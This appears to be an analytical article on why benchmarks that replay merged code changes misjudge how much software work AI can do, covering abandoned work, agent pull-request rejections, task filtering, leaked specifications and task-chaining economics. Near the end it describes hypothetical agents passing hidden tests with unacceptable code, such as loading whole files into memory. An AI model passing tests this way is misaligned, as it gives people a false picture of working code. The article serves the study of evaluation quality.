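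If a company rebuilt such a benchmark every year, the loop would have to find harder changes or raise the threshold as models improved, to keep the pass rate under 85%. The pass rate could then stay around 65% for years while the share of the work that AI can do doubled.

The choice of grader also affects the scores. In two related benchmarks, the researchers compared verdicts from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both graders ranked the agents identically, but Claude's scores were about 11.5 points higher, more than twice the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Either grader would work for choosing a model, but a team estimating how much of its work AI can do would get two different answers and couldn't tell from the scores which was more accurate.

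Task selection also affects the size of a model's lead. Opus 4.7 led Sonnet 4.6 by 2 points on the second group's original tasks and by 8 points after the meta-agent had looked for tasks that separated them. Some of that increase may be chance, since each version had only 96 tasks. But searching for tasks on which stronger models do better tends to make their measured lead larger than their lead on a typical change.

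## What repository records leave out

OpenAI, Google and Meta all built their replays from changes that engineers had finished. To find out how much work never results in a finished change, researchers have to use surveys of engineers' time, ticket systems, unmerged pull requests, and benchmark builders' counts of the changes they discard.

### Hours that produce no code

In June and July 2024, researchers asked 6,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over their last five workdays. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for the 484 who completed the survey. Communication and meetings took the most time, at about 12% of the week. Coding came next at about 11%. Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%.

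These shares are probably medians. If they were averages, the other eleven activities would have to fill 57% of the week, but at no more than about 5% each, they could fill only about 55%. Medians need not add up to 100%, so their sum wouldn't show how much of a typical week went into code.

Debugging, refactoring and writing tests often end up in merged changes too, and many meetings are about a change that somebody later merges, so 11% is not the share of work that a replay could cover. Suppose an engineer spent 8 hours on meetings and design for a feature, 8 on coding and debugging, and 4 on review and release. An agent that reproduces the patch from a written description has done only the coding and debugging. If the evaluator weights the task by all 20 hours, the agent gets credit for design decisions that it never had to make.

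Kumar and colleagues asked developers which tasks they would most like to see automated, and 242 answered. The most common answers were documentation (82 mentions), setting up and maintaining development environments (66), writing tests (60), tracking tasks (47), security and compliance (40), and handling incidents and customer issues (38). Replays cover little of this work. In most of them, the evaluator sets up the environment before the agent starts.

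The survey has its own selection problem, because only 8% of the invited developers completed it, and those with a busy week may have been less likely to finish it. It covers only Microsoft, relies on memory, and coincided with a security push there that may have changed what people were doing. It also predates the agents that now write much of the merged code at some companies, which have presumably cut the hours people spend on coding. The invented company in the worked example spent half its hours on work without code, a figure the survey makes plausible but can't confirm.

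### Tickets and pull requests that go nowhere

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, makes its tickets and code reviews public, so outsiders can see where work stops. Tickets describe work to do, and code reviews are Wikimedia's equivalent of pull requests. Pope and Sillito's *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) compared work that followed outages with a random sample of other work from the same ten years. Of the 492 ordinary tickets in the sample, people had resolved 61.6%, abandoned 19.9% and left the rest open. But of the 2,203 code reviews in the study, 92.5% were merged and only about 7% were abandoned.

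Most of the work that Wikimedia loses is lost before anybody submits code, so someone who looked only at code reviews would conclude that it loses very little.

Some abandoned tickets don't represent lost work. Duplicates made up 8.7% of the ordinary tickets and invalid ones another 4.1%. Without those, the share resolved rises to about 71%. Some open tickets will still get finished, and declining a request may take only minutes, so the share of hours lost is probably well below the share of tickets. Still, engineers resolved 46 of the 53 high-priority tickets but only 18 of the 42 low-priority ones, so merged work at Wikimedia leans towards what somebody considered urgent. It isn't clear whether AI does better or worse on urgent work.

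In *On Wasted Contributions*, Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2021) searched ten large open-source projects for pull requests that outside contributors had abandoned. They found 4,450 among 265,325, or 1.7%. An industry report they cite gives 8%, but that figure includes pull requests that maintainers turned down. Their search also relied on phrases such as "no response" in the discussion, so it would have missed people who left without anyone remarking on it.

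Contributors were more likely to abandon pull requests that were complex, came from newcomers or went through long reviews. The researchers read a sample of 354 abandoned pull requests and found that the most common reasons included trouble addressing the maintainers' comments, a lack of review, failing automated checks and conflicts with other people's changes. If AI also does worse on complex changes, this kind of abandonment inflates the replay score, because the hard cases never reach the evaluator.

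Abandoned changes may not have absorbed much effort. *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (2019) gives figures for three projects, and in all three, abandoned changes stayed open slightly longer than merged ones but went through fewer revisions. At Eclipse, for example, abandoned changes averaged 1.62 revisions and merged ones 2.36. However, revisions reflect effort during review and are a poor measure of the hours spent writing the code beforehand.

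### What happened to agents' pull requests

Agents now submit pull requests, and several research teams have studied the ones that failed. Most of the teams used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub from January to August 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the success rates are out of date. The reasons for rejection are more useful here, because many have little to do with an agent's skill.

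In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents in GitHub projects with some popularity. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, including 84% of those for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. The unmerged pull requests were somewhat larger and failed more automated checks.

Even the merge rate depends on which pull requests are counted. Ehsani and colleagues report that 43% of the pull requests from GitHub Copilot's agent were merged. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, report 55% from the same collection. Both count about 2,140 merged pull requests, but Nakashima and colleagues exclude those still open from the total. By their method, the rate for people was 82.6%, and one agent, OpenAI's Codex, had a higher rate, 85.8%.

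Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), probably the most careful attempt to separate an agent's mistakes from other causes of rejection. They found clear failures by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% had causes in the project's workflow, such as a duplicate submission or a long period of inactivity. The remaining 33.1% showed no observable reason.

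| Study | Rejected agent pull requests examined | Faulty work by the agent | No reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 24% | 38%, closed without meaningful human review |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 35.7% | 33.1% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | About 2% | 69.0% |

The studies disagree mostly because they rely on different evidence. Peralta and colleagues excluded pull requests without human comments and treated a failed automated check as a sign of failure. Nakashima and colleagues used the review discussion and recorded the reason as unknown where nobody had explained the decision. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) is closer to Nakashima and colleagues' end of the range, attributing 4.4% of the rejections of Claude Code's pull requests to technical problems.

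Reading only the rejections that come with an explanation would not solve the problem. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which most rejected pull requests had no comments on the code. Among those with review comments, functional failures were the main cause of rejection. Reviewers may be more willing to comment when they find a bug than when they lose interest. If so, the explained rejections overstate how often the code was at fault.

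Applying Manski's method for missing data to Peralta and colleagues' sample gives the narrowest range that the records support for the share of rejections caused by agents. The share is 35.7% if none of the unexplained rejections were the agents' fault and 68.8% if all of them were.

### Why an unmerged change is not a failed one

A good pull request can still go unmerged. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, 142 of the 600 rejected pull requests duplicated work in another one. Some rejected pull requests were never meant to be merged, including one marked that way in its title. The agent Devin automatically closes its own pull requests after a period of inactivity, and Nakashima and colleagues attribute 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity. *VeeReview* (2026) summarizes research on agents' bug fixes in which inactivity was the most common of 14 reasons for not merging, at 17.3%, while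 failed automated checks accounted for 6.9%.

Pull requests written by people have similar outcomes. Nakashima and colleagues sampled rejected ones and found that 62.4% had no explanation. The most common stated reason was that the project had adopted a different solution.

Merging is also an imperfect sign of success. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of the merged agent pull requests they read had needed a reviewer's feedback or edits. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, report that 90.6% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review comments. Someone may still have looked at them, but a merge isn't always evidence of a thorough review. This is also true of people's work. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pull Request Decision Explained*, collected 3.3 million pull requests from before coding agents and found that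 the submitter had personally integrated 43.6% of them.

The more serious problem for a replay is that agents' successes and failures now affect which changes become test material. Maintainers merged agents' documentation much more often than their performance work. A company that builds a replay from its latest merged changes will therefore collect many tasks that an AI system has already completed, and few that one tried and failed. A failed task stays out of the record unless an engineer takes over and finishes it. Meta's Harvest benchmark is an extreme case because it consists entirely of tasks that AI systems completed.

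Without abandoned work, a replay also can't test whether an agent recognizes requests it should turn down. Sometimes declining is the right response, because the feature would take too much work to maintain or a colleague has already built something similar. An engineer who realizes this in an hour may save the team a month. Every task in an ordinary replay has a merged solution, so an agent that always writes code is never penalized for not asking whether the code should be written.

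### The dead ends behind a merged change

The record of a merged change can also leave out hours of work, such as two failed designs that an engineer may have tried before finding one that worked. Many teams "squash" a pull request before merging it, which combines all its intermediate steps into a single change. *PR-SZZ* (2022) notes that this practice loses information about the development activity. Experiments that the engineer never uploaded leave even less of a record.

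The Wikimedia data give some idea of how much work a small patch can hide. More than half of the merged changes that followed outages were in one repository, which holds the configuration of Wikimedia's servers, and the median change there was 6 lines long. Yet the tickets for post-outage work were open for a median of 68 days, compared with 29 for other tickets, and had a median of 19 recorded actions instead of 11. When Pope and Sillito read 40 of these tickets, they found people still investigating how the system behaved, trying to reproduce the outage in a test environment and evaluating trial versions of a fix. (Days open are a poor measure of hours worked, since a ticket can sit untouched for weeks.)

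Some failed attempts do appear in the records. One ticket can have several code reviews, and Pope and Sillito point out that abandoning one did not always end the proposed work. A replay that starts from the successful review omits the others.

When a repository omits failed attempts, how much this distorts a score depends on the task specification. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours on two failed designs and then 6 hours on the one that works. If the agent succeeds with only the original request, it has arguably replaced all 36 hours of work. If its instructions describe the final design, it has replaced about 6, because the engineer had already found that the other two don't work. An evaluator who writes the instructions with the finished change at hand can easily include the answer to the hard part by accident.

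### Missing links and mixed changes

Even finished work may be missing from a replay if nobody connected the code to the request behind it. An evaluator who takes the task description from a bug report needs a link between that report and the fix. Bird and colleagues reported in *Fair and Balanced?* (2009) that engineers label only a fraction of their bug fixes in the code history, and found strong evidence that the labelled ones are a biased sample. A bug-prediction model trained on such data may work well on the kinds of bugs that engineers tend to label and badly on the rest.

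Links are also missing at Wikimedia, where engineers list follow-up actions after an outage. Pope and Sillito extracted 1,362 of these actions and found that 411 (30%) did not link to a ticket, a code review or anything else. Some of that work may well have been done, but an evaluator who followed the links would miss it. Some of the existing links also pointed to the wrong ticket.

A pipeline can avoid this bias by not requiring a linked request, but it then needs another source of task descriptions. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach at Microsoft with 1,000 tasks from 11 private repositories. For 727 of the tasks, the description was a cleaned-up version of the pull request's title. Another 39 used a template based on the title, and 234 used a summary of the change. The best model solved 14.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Part of that low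 score probably comes from the setup, because the model had only 12 turns per attempt and a title may leave out details that the hidden tests check. Requiring linked requests would have given the model more information but excluded any work that engineers had not documented.

Another difficulty is that engineers often fix a bug, rename a few variables and tidy up a neighboring function in the same change. Herzig and Zeller (2013), in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, found that up to 15% of the bug fixes in five open-source Java projects combined separate changes.

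An evaluator has no fully satisfactory way to handle changes that mix a bug fix with other edits. If the agent has to reproduce everything, it may fail because it didn't guess at a cleanup that wasn't in the bug report. If the tests cover only the bug fix, the agent can pass without doing the rest of the work, although the engineer's hours include it. Qi and colleagues exclude a change when they can't separate the relevant part from unrelated edits. This makes the tests fairer, but it probably removes more large changes than small ones, since a one-line fix has little room for unrelated edits.

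### From candidate changes to runnable tasks

The last losses occur when evaluators turn the surviving changes into tests. Later benchmarks followed the approach of SWE-bench, which drew on twelve popular Python projects. The table compares SWE-bench's counts with those from the second of two batches that Qi and colleagues built from Microsoft's private repositories.

| Pipeline | Stage | Changes left | Share of the start |
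|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Pull requests collected | 93,139 | 100% |
| | Merged, with a linked issue and changed tests | 11,407 | 12.2% |
| | Installs, and a test fails before the change and passes after | 2,294 | 2.5% |
| Change2Task, second private batch | Pull requests found | 16,601 | 100% |
| | Meets the basic eligibility rules | 2,736 | 16.5% |
| | Builders attempted to make a task | 760 | 4.6% |
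| | Passed every check | 703 | 4.2% |
| | Selected for the final set | 500 | 3.0% |

Both pipelines end up with about 3% of what they started from, and both lose most of it to simple rules before any difficult engineering. In the Microsoft batch, 703 of the 760 attempts (92.5%) succeeded, but the tool attempted only changes that had passed the eligibility rules, which removed 13,865 of the original 16,601. Leaving some eligible changes unattempted doesn't bias the sample if the builders picked at random, but the eligibility rules do bias it because they select for particular features of the work.

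Qi and colleagues, like the Meta team behind Harvest, recreate an old task by undoing its change in a recent version of the code. That version must still contain the changed behavior, so a feature the company later deleted or replaced can't become a task. The task also needs a runnable check. Qi and colleagues note that changes to performance, services, interfaces and hardware may need project-specific checks. A pipeline without them will miss much of that work.

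For a separate public set, Qi and colleagues started with 1,783 records from existing benchmarks and finished with 900 tasks. The records had already been filtered once, and this second round removed about half of them. The largest early losses were 288 changes without a runnable recent version of the code and 262 without enough evidence of what the change was meant to do. Another 230 failed during construction, for reasons including unstable test setups and tests that did not fail or pass when they should have.

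The two private batches show how much the choice of changes can affect the score. Each had 500 tasks from the same company and went through the same pipeline. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 27.2% of the first batch in at least one of three attempts, but only 2.0% of the second. The overall score of 14.6% is the average of the two. If the second batch had been twice as large, the overall score would have been about 10%.

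The mix of task types explains little of this gap. The first batch had 39 tasks that asked for new tests, which this model is comparatively good at, and the second had only 4. But if the model had succeeded on each task type at the same rate as in a mixed sample of 500, the batches would have differed by about 4 points instead of 25. The source of the code may matter more. One repository supplied 20% of the first batch and 67% of the second, and its tasks may be unusually hard or have unusually poor descriptions. Whatever the cause, a manager who saw only the first batch would have judged the model's ability very differently from one who saw only the second.

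Hardly anyone has checked whether the tasks that survive such filters are easier than the ones that don't, though RealSWE, another benchmark, did check its own selection. In a related comparison, Qi and colleagues had four agents attempt the 900 public tasks in both their original and their recreated form. The agents solved 41.1% of the tasks in each form, so recreating a task did not make it easier or harder on average. But every task in that comparison had survived the filters, so the result doesn't show whether the excluded tasks were harder.

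In the same project, Qi and colleagues used a tool that rebuilds old versions of software to get 195 of the 230 rejected changes to run in their original form. Running the four agents on those 195 and comparing the results with their results on the original versions of the 900 would show whether the last round of filtering had favored easier work.

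## Theory and experiments on cutting work into tasks

Every merged change was part of a larger, vaguer problem. Someone noticed the problem, judged it worth solving, picked out a piece that one person could finish and a colleague could review, and found a solution that worked. A replay tests whether an agent can do that piece, but not whether the agent could have picked it out.

### One complaint, three merged changes

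Suppose the support team at an accounting-software company tells the engineers that "exports are unreliable at the end of the month". An engineer reads the server logs and finds that small exports work, while large ones take longer than the 30 seconds the server allows. Customers then click the export button again, which slows the server for everyone. The engineer decides against renting bigger servers because the data keep growing, and plans three changes. The first helps the database find a client's records faster. The second runs large exports in the background and emails the customer a link. The third ignores repeated clicks while an export is running.

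Months later, an evaluator finds three merged pull requests and writes a specification for each. The second specification might read: "Run exports of more than 10,000 rows as a background job and email the user a link when the file is ready." The engineer has already made most of the hard decisions by then.

| Decision | What the engineer worked out | How the replay settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | The complaint points to a real fault that is worth a week's work | The task exists, so the work is worth doing |
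| The cause | Large exports exceed the time limit, and repeated clicks make it worse | The request already targets the cause |
| The approach | Background jobs are better than bigger servers | The request names background jobs |
| The limits | Small exports can stay as they are | The request gives the 10,000-row threshold |
| The division | Three changes, in an order that keeps the product working | The agent gets one change, with any earlier ones already in place |
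| The finish line | Customers can export their data at the end of the month | Tests check this one change |

An agent that passes two of the three tasks scores 67%, but if it failed the second, large exports may still time out. If the engineer had misjudged the cause, an agent could pass all three tasks without helping the customers.

### Hindsight in the specification

Evaluators can't easily avoid revealing some of these decisions. The specification has to include any function name that the hidden tests rely on, or good solutions will fail, but adding much more than the name starts to give away the design.

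*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines this problem in several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, a public collection of tasks that are longer and harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the agent has to add a function to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The function picks a suitable language setting. A minimal hint gives the function's name, location and arguments. The full hint is thirteen times as long and also names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, which leaves the agent much less to design.

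Extra names alone made little difference to GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly strong model. It solved 69.5% of 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks when the hints disclosed an average of 1.2 names per task, and between 70.2% and 72.5% when they disclosed more, up to an average of 17.2. Descriptions of what the code should do raised scores further, but they also revealed parts of the solution.

Some specifications reveal much more of the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of that benchmark, lists 22 tasks with leaked solutions. Its builders repaired 18 and discarded 4. The instructions for these tasks described the original patch file by file or copied expected values from the tests.

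*AfterVibe* (2026) describes a procedure that shows how much knowledge a specification may need. A coding agent that has never seen a change tries to rebuild it from a written specification alone. If the result falls short, a language model rewrites the specification to close the gap, and the agent tries again. The specification has separate parts for the rationale, the essential design decisions and "undiscoverable facts", all of which people once had to work out.

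### The same tasks with shorter requests

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of including less information in a request. It first compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, people stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, with at most incidental details such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions contained so little.

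The researchers then sorted the text of 381 of the benchmark's task descriptions by the kind of information it contained. For a bug, the kinds were the problem, the desired behavior, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and anything else. For a feature, they were the request, the motivation and anything else. The researchers produced several versions of each task by leaving out some kinds and rewriting the rest in a casual style, while keeping the same code and hidden tests.

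Seven models' solve rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points when the requests resembled real ones. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. With four of the models, the researchers also removed one kind of information at a time. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and the incidental details lowered the solve rate on bug fixes by only 1.8 points in total, but removing the desired behavior lowered it by another 8.0. The desired behavior appeared in only 5.4% of the real bug requests, compared with 73.5% of the benchmark's. The casual style had no consistent effect.

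Part of the 8-point loss may come from the tests. In SWE-bench Pro, the text about desired behavior includes requirements that people wrote to match what the hidden tests check, so an agent without that text could fix the bug sensibly and still fail. The agents also could not ask questions, and the seven models did not include the strongest ones of the time. However, even the shortest request concerned a single problem that someone had solved with a single patch. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a less detailed description, and the effect of giving an agent the original, undivided problem could be much larger.

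### A filter that kept the harder tasks

Kim and colleagues started with 1,229 tasks and could use only those whose descriptions contained every kind of information (for some bugs, they added the environment themselves). That left 403, and quality checks removed another 22. One might expect such a filter to favor easy work, since a full description should help the agent. The researchers checked this by comparing the 381 selected tasks with the 848 excluded ones:

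| | Selected | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 381 | 848 |
| Solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Average lines edited in the engineers' patch | 134 | 94 |

The selected tasks were neither easier nor smaller than the rest. The model solved about 60.2% of all 1,229 tasks, so the selection lowered its score by 6.3 points. The realistic requests lowered the average model's score by roughly as much.

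The mix of tasks explains some of this. Half of the selected tasks were feature requests, compared with 23% of the excluded ones, and the model did worse on features. If the selected tasks had the same mix as the excluded ones, the model's score on them would be about 57%, which would close around a third of the gap. The filter may also have favored tasks from SWE-bench Pro, because they come with extra written requirements. More generally, people may write more about complicated work, so a filter for detailed descriptions can select difficult tasks.

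This is good evidence against assuming that every filter favors easy work. It can't show that filters are harmless overall, because all 1,229 tasks came from benchmarks whose builders had already required a merged patch and working tests. The comparison also used only one model, and it didn't test how AI would do on requests that never led to a testable change or on the underspecified requests that Meta removed from its Harvest benchmark.

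### Requests that leave the decisions to the agent

Some evaluations leave more of the decisions to the agent. In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Surge AI, agents get requests such as "Make this faster" or "Can we safely cache this?" Staff-level software engineers, who rank well above the level at which someone else defines the problem, wrote its 60 tasks, 38 of them in private production code. Sometimes the right response is a warning or a question, with no code.

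Each task has a hidden list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all the important ones. There are about six important criteria per task, and more than half of them are about something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent questioned a false assumption or accurately reported what it had tested.

In one task, a user asks for a typo fix in a server configuration file. The edit is trivial, but deploying it could replace the load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. A good engineer would say so first. In another task, a user of a charity app asks for a way to split donations between organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one that passed 267 tests, but the app already had that feature. Neither problem would appear in a replay whose specification was "build this" and whose tests checked only the code.

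In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. The other 16 models passed between 9.4% and 33.9%. As with OpenAI's 20 hard problems, the selection works against AI, because every task was built around a place where a frontier model had failed. Agents also could not get questions answered before finishing. Scores are rising quickly, though, as Fable 5.1 passed only 32.2%.

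Research is even more open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one agent per paper. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. Each had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

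The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, which was in the surrounding software. The researchers also extended the deadline from five days to six and asked the agents to make their papers easier to understand. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never started over. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

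So the agents could split the question into experiments, but they could not revise the plan when the first experiments gave disappointing results. Replaying the original researchers' code would not have tested their ability to revise a plan, because the merged code follows the plan that worked. In the same group's earlier *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent completed a much more familiar kind of project. It built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review into the App Store.

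Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the problems recurred. Both models now have stronger successors, which may do better.

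### Ten steps in a row

Even if an agent is very good at each piece of a project, it can fail at the whole. Suppose a project takes ten steps, each of which depends on the ones before, and the agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Replaying the ten steps would give a result of 95%, because each test starts from code in which engineers had already done the earlier steps correctly. An agent that works through the project alone has to build on any mistakes it made in earlier steps.

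The 60% figure depends on how failures at different steps are related. The agent would complete 95% of projects if all ten steps failed on the same projects, but only 50% if no project had more than one failure.

Checking can help a lot. Let *q* be the probability of success at one step and *c* the probability that a check catches a failure. If the agent gets one more try whenever the check catches one, its success rate at that step becomes

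q + (1 − q) × c × q

With *q* at 0.95 and a perfect check, the chance of success is 99.75% per step and 97.5% for all ten steps. If the check catches only half of the failures, the agent completes about 77% of projects. Both figures assume that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that misunderstood the request may well fail again in the same way, and then checking adds little unless someone also explains the mistake.

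The pass rule in *sudo L7* has a similar effect. If an attempt has to meet six independent criteria, an agent that meets each one 90% of the time passes only 53% of its attempts. The agent with the top score on that benchmark could therefore still meet most of the individual criteria.

Someone also has to check the work, either after every step or only at the end. The table shows the average number of human checks in a ten-step project if the agent repeats failed work until it succeeds.

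| Success rate per step | All ten succeed on the first try | Checks if people check only the end | Checks if people check every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 35.4 | 14.3 |

At 95%, it is much cheaper to let the agent finish and start over when the result is wrong. At 70%, people are better off checking as they go. (The comparison treats every check as equally long, although reviewing ten steps at once probably takes longer than reviewing one.)

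### Why a task's neighbors matter

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic model on this trade-off. A job in their model is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result, which they call augmentation. A company can also let AI do several steps in a row and have a person check only the last one. The unchecked steps in such a chain are automated. If checking the end of the chain takes time *t* and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q₁* to *qₙ*, the expected human time is

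t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the first two are cheaper by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or about 35.4. If AI does all three steps in a chain, only the final result needs a check, and the cost is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or about 15.6. The company does best by giving AI the second step even though AI usually fails at it, because if a person did that step, a person would also have to do or check the expensive first step. A manager who saw the 30% pass rate for the second step would probably have kept a person on it.

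The order of the steps can also decide whether a company uses AI at all. In another example, AI succeeds 70% of the time at two steps and 30% of the time at two others, so a replay that counted each step once would report 50%. If the two easier steps are next to each other, having AI do them as a chain lowers the total cost from 28 to about 24.2, so AI does half of the steps. If the harder steps separate them, doing everything by hand has the lowest total cost, so AI does none of the steps even though the replay would still report 50%.

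There is some evidence for this in how people use AI. Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of occupations with data on which tasks people bring to the chatbot Claude. AI-performed tasks came in runs of 1.45 on average, which is short but longer than chance would produce. With controls for the type of task or occupation, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be performed by AI if the task next to it was. In a separate catalogue of business processes, AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to AI were more scattered. The researchers did not detect this pattern in the occupation data, where a language model had to guess the order of tasks. These are all associations, and neighboring tasks might both suit AI because they are similar.

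The model also includes a cost for handing work from one person to another. This cost is low at "natural seams", the paper's term for points where someone has finished a self-contained piece that is easy to describe, and high where the next person has to reconstruct what the last one was thinking. Merged changes usually end at natural seams, since an engineer had to explain each one to a reviewer. A replay therefore tests AI on work that people have already divided at points where it is easy to hand over.

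Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a related conclusion in *O-Ring Automation*, using a model named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an O-ring model, the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the individual tasks, so one task done badly ruins the whole. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend longer on the others.

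An invented example shows why tasks can't always be valued separately. A worker splits a day equally between two tasks and does each at a quality of 0.5. Output is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine can do either task at a quality of 0.4, which is worse than the worker. But if the machine takes the first task and the worker spends the whole day on the second, raising its quality to 1, output rises to 0.4. If a machine then takes the second task as well, output falls to 0.16. Automating the second task therefore raises output if the worker still does the first, but lowers it if a machine already does.

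Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, adding them up one by one overstates how much labor AI will displace. An automation share is such a sum, so even a company that measured it without selection bias could not infer from a share of 30% that it needs 30% fewer engineers.

### Who does the cutting, and what it costs

Replay scores may deserve a discount because people did the hard part, dividing the work into tasks, before the test began. But organizations already divide work for their human employees and could learn to do so for AI. If that takes little effort, success on well-cut tasks is a reasonable forecast of what a company could automate after some reorganization.

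Some evidence supports the optimistic view. In *RealSWE*, stating the desired behavior, often in a few sentences, raised scores on bug fixes by 8 points. Agents can also divide some work themselves. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), agents built whole programs, either alone or by delegating parts to other agents. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. It helped more on hard tasks. In rebuilding a database tool, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. But it reached 75% alone when given a short instruction to explore the original program first and check its work against that program. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without that instruction, and helpers added only 2 points.

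In that example, however, the agent had a working copy of the program it was supposed to build, so it could run the copy to see the right behavior. The agents in the research study had no such reference, and they did far worse. This suggests that dividing up work takes little effort once someone knows what the result should be, and that finding this out may be the hard part.

Companies may also resist new divisions of work for a while and then reorganize suddenly. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) argues that standardized interfaces between pieces of work can trigger such reorganizations. But AI that only reduces the loss of context could lead companies to regroup tasks into different jobs without automating any of them.

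The disagreement comes down to hours that a replay doesn't record. Suppose an engineer can build something in *b* hours once the plan is clear, and AI succeeds at building it with probability *s*. Writing the plan down for the AI takes *x* extra hours and checking the result takes *v*. If the engineer does the building by hand whenever the AI fails, the expected saving is

s × b − x − v

Take a ten-hour job with *s* at 80% and *x* and *v* at one hour each. If the engineer needs one hour to decide what to build and nine to build it, AI saves 5.2 hours. If deciding takes five hours and building takes five, AI saves only 2. A replay would report 80% in both cases. (The formula leaves out any time that people spend steering the agent while it works.)

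The extra hours matter least when one plan covers many changes. An engineer who writes instructions for moving one program to a new logging system can reuse them for 200 others, so *x* is close to zero for each. The complaint about exports at the end of the month needed its own investigation, and the next vague complaint probably will too.

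## Audits of whether a passing score means acceptable work

To estimate how many hours AI saves, a company has to know how often the AI's work is good enough to use. In a replay, that number comes from a grader. Several groups have checked graders by having experienced engineers review the same work or the tests behind the score. They found that graders sometimes pass unacceptable work and sometimes fail acceptable work.

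### How a grader reaches a verdict

Most replays use hidden tests, typically the ones that came with the original change. When the agent finishes, the evaluator runs them on the agent's code, usually along with the project's older tests to catch anything it broke. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

Tests can pass bad work, which is called a false positive, because they check only what somebody thought to check. At the invented accounting-software company, one change ran exports of more than 10,000 rows in the background and emailed the customer a link. A test for it might export 10,001 rows and check that an email goes out. An agent could pass by loading the whole file into memory, which works for 10,001 rows but crashes the server for the largest clients. It could also pass with 200 lines of code copied from elsewhere in the program, which a reviewer would object to but the test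 wouldn't detect.

The same test could also be too strict and fail good work, which is called a false negative. It might require a background job named "large_export" because the engineer used that name. An agent that picked another name would fail, even though customers would still get their files.

Some evaluators instead have a language model compare the agent's patch with the engineers' patch. This works for changes without tests, and the model can ignore differences in naming. But a grader that only reads code can miss a bug that appears when the program runs, and it can penalize a sound solution for differing from the engineers' patch, as happened in Meta's Benchmark Factory.

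### Working code that still needed repair

METR published a small study of hidden tests in August 2025. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects, and each had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours (1.3 hours on average). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the tests.

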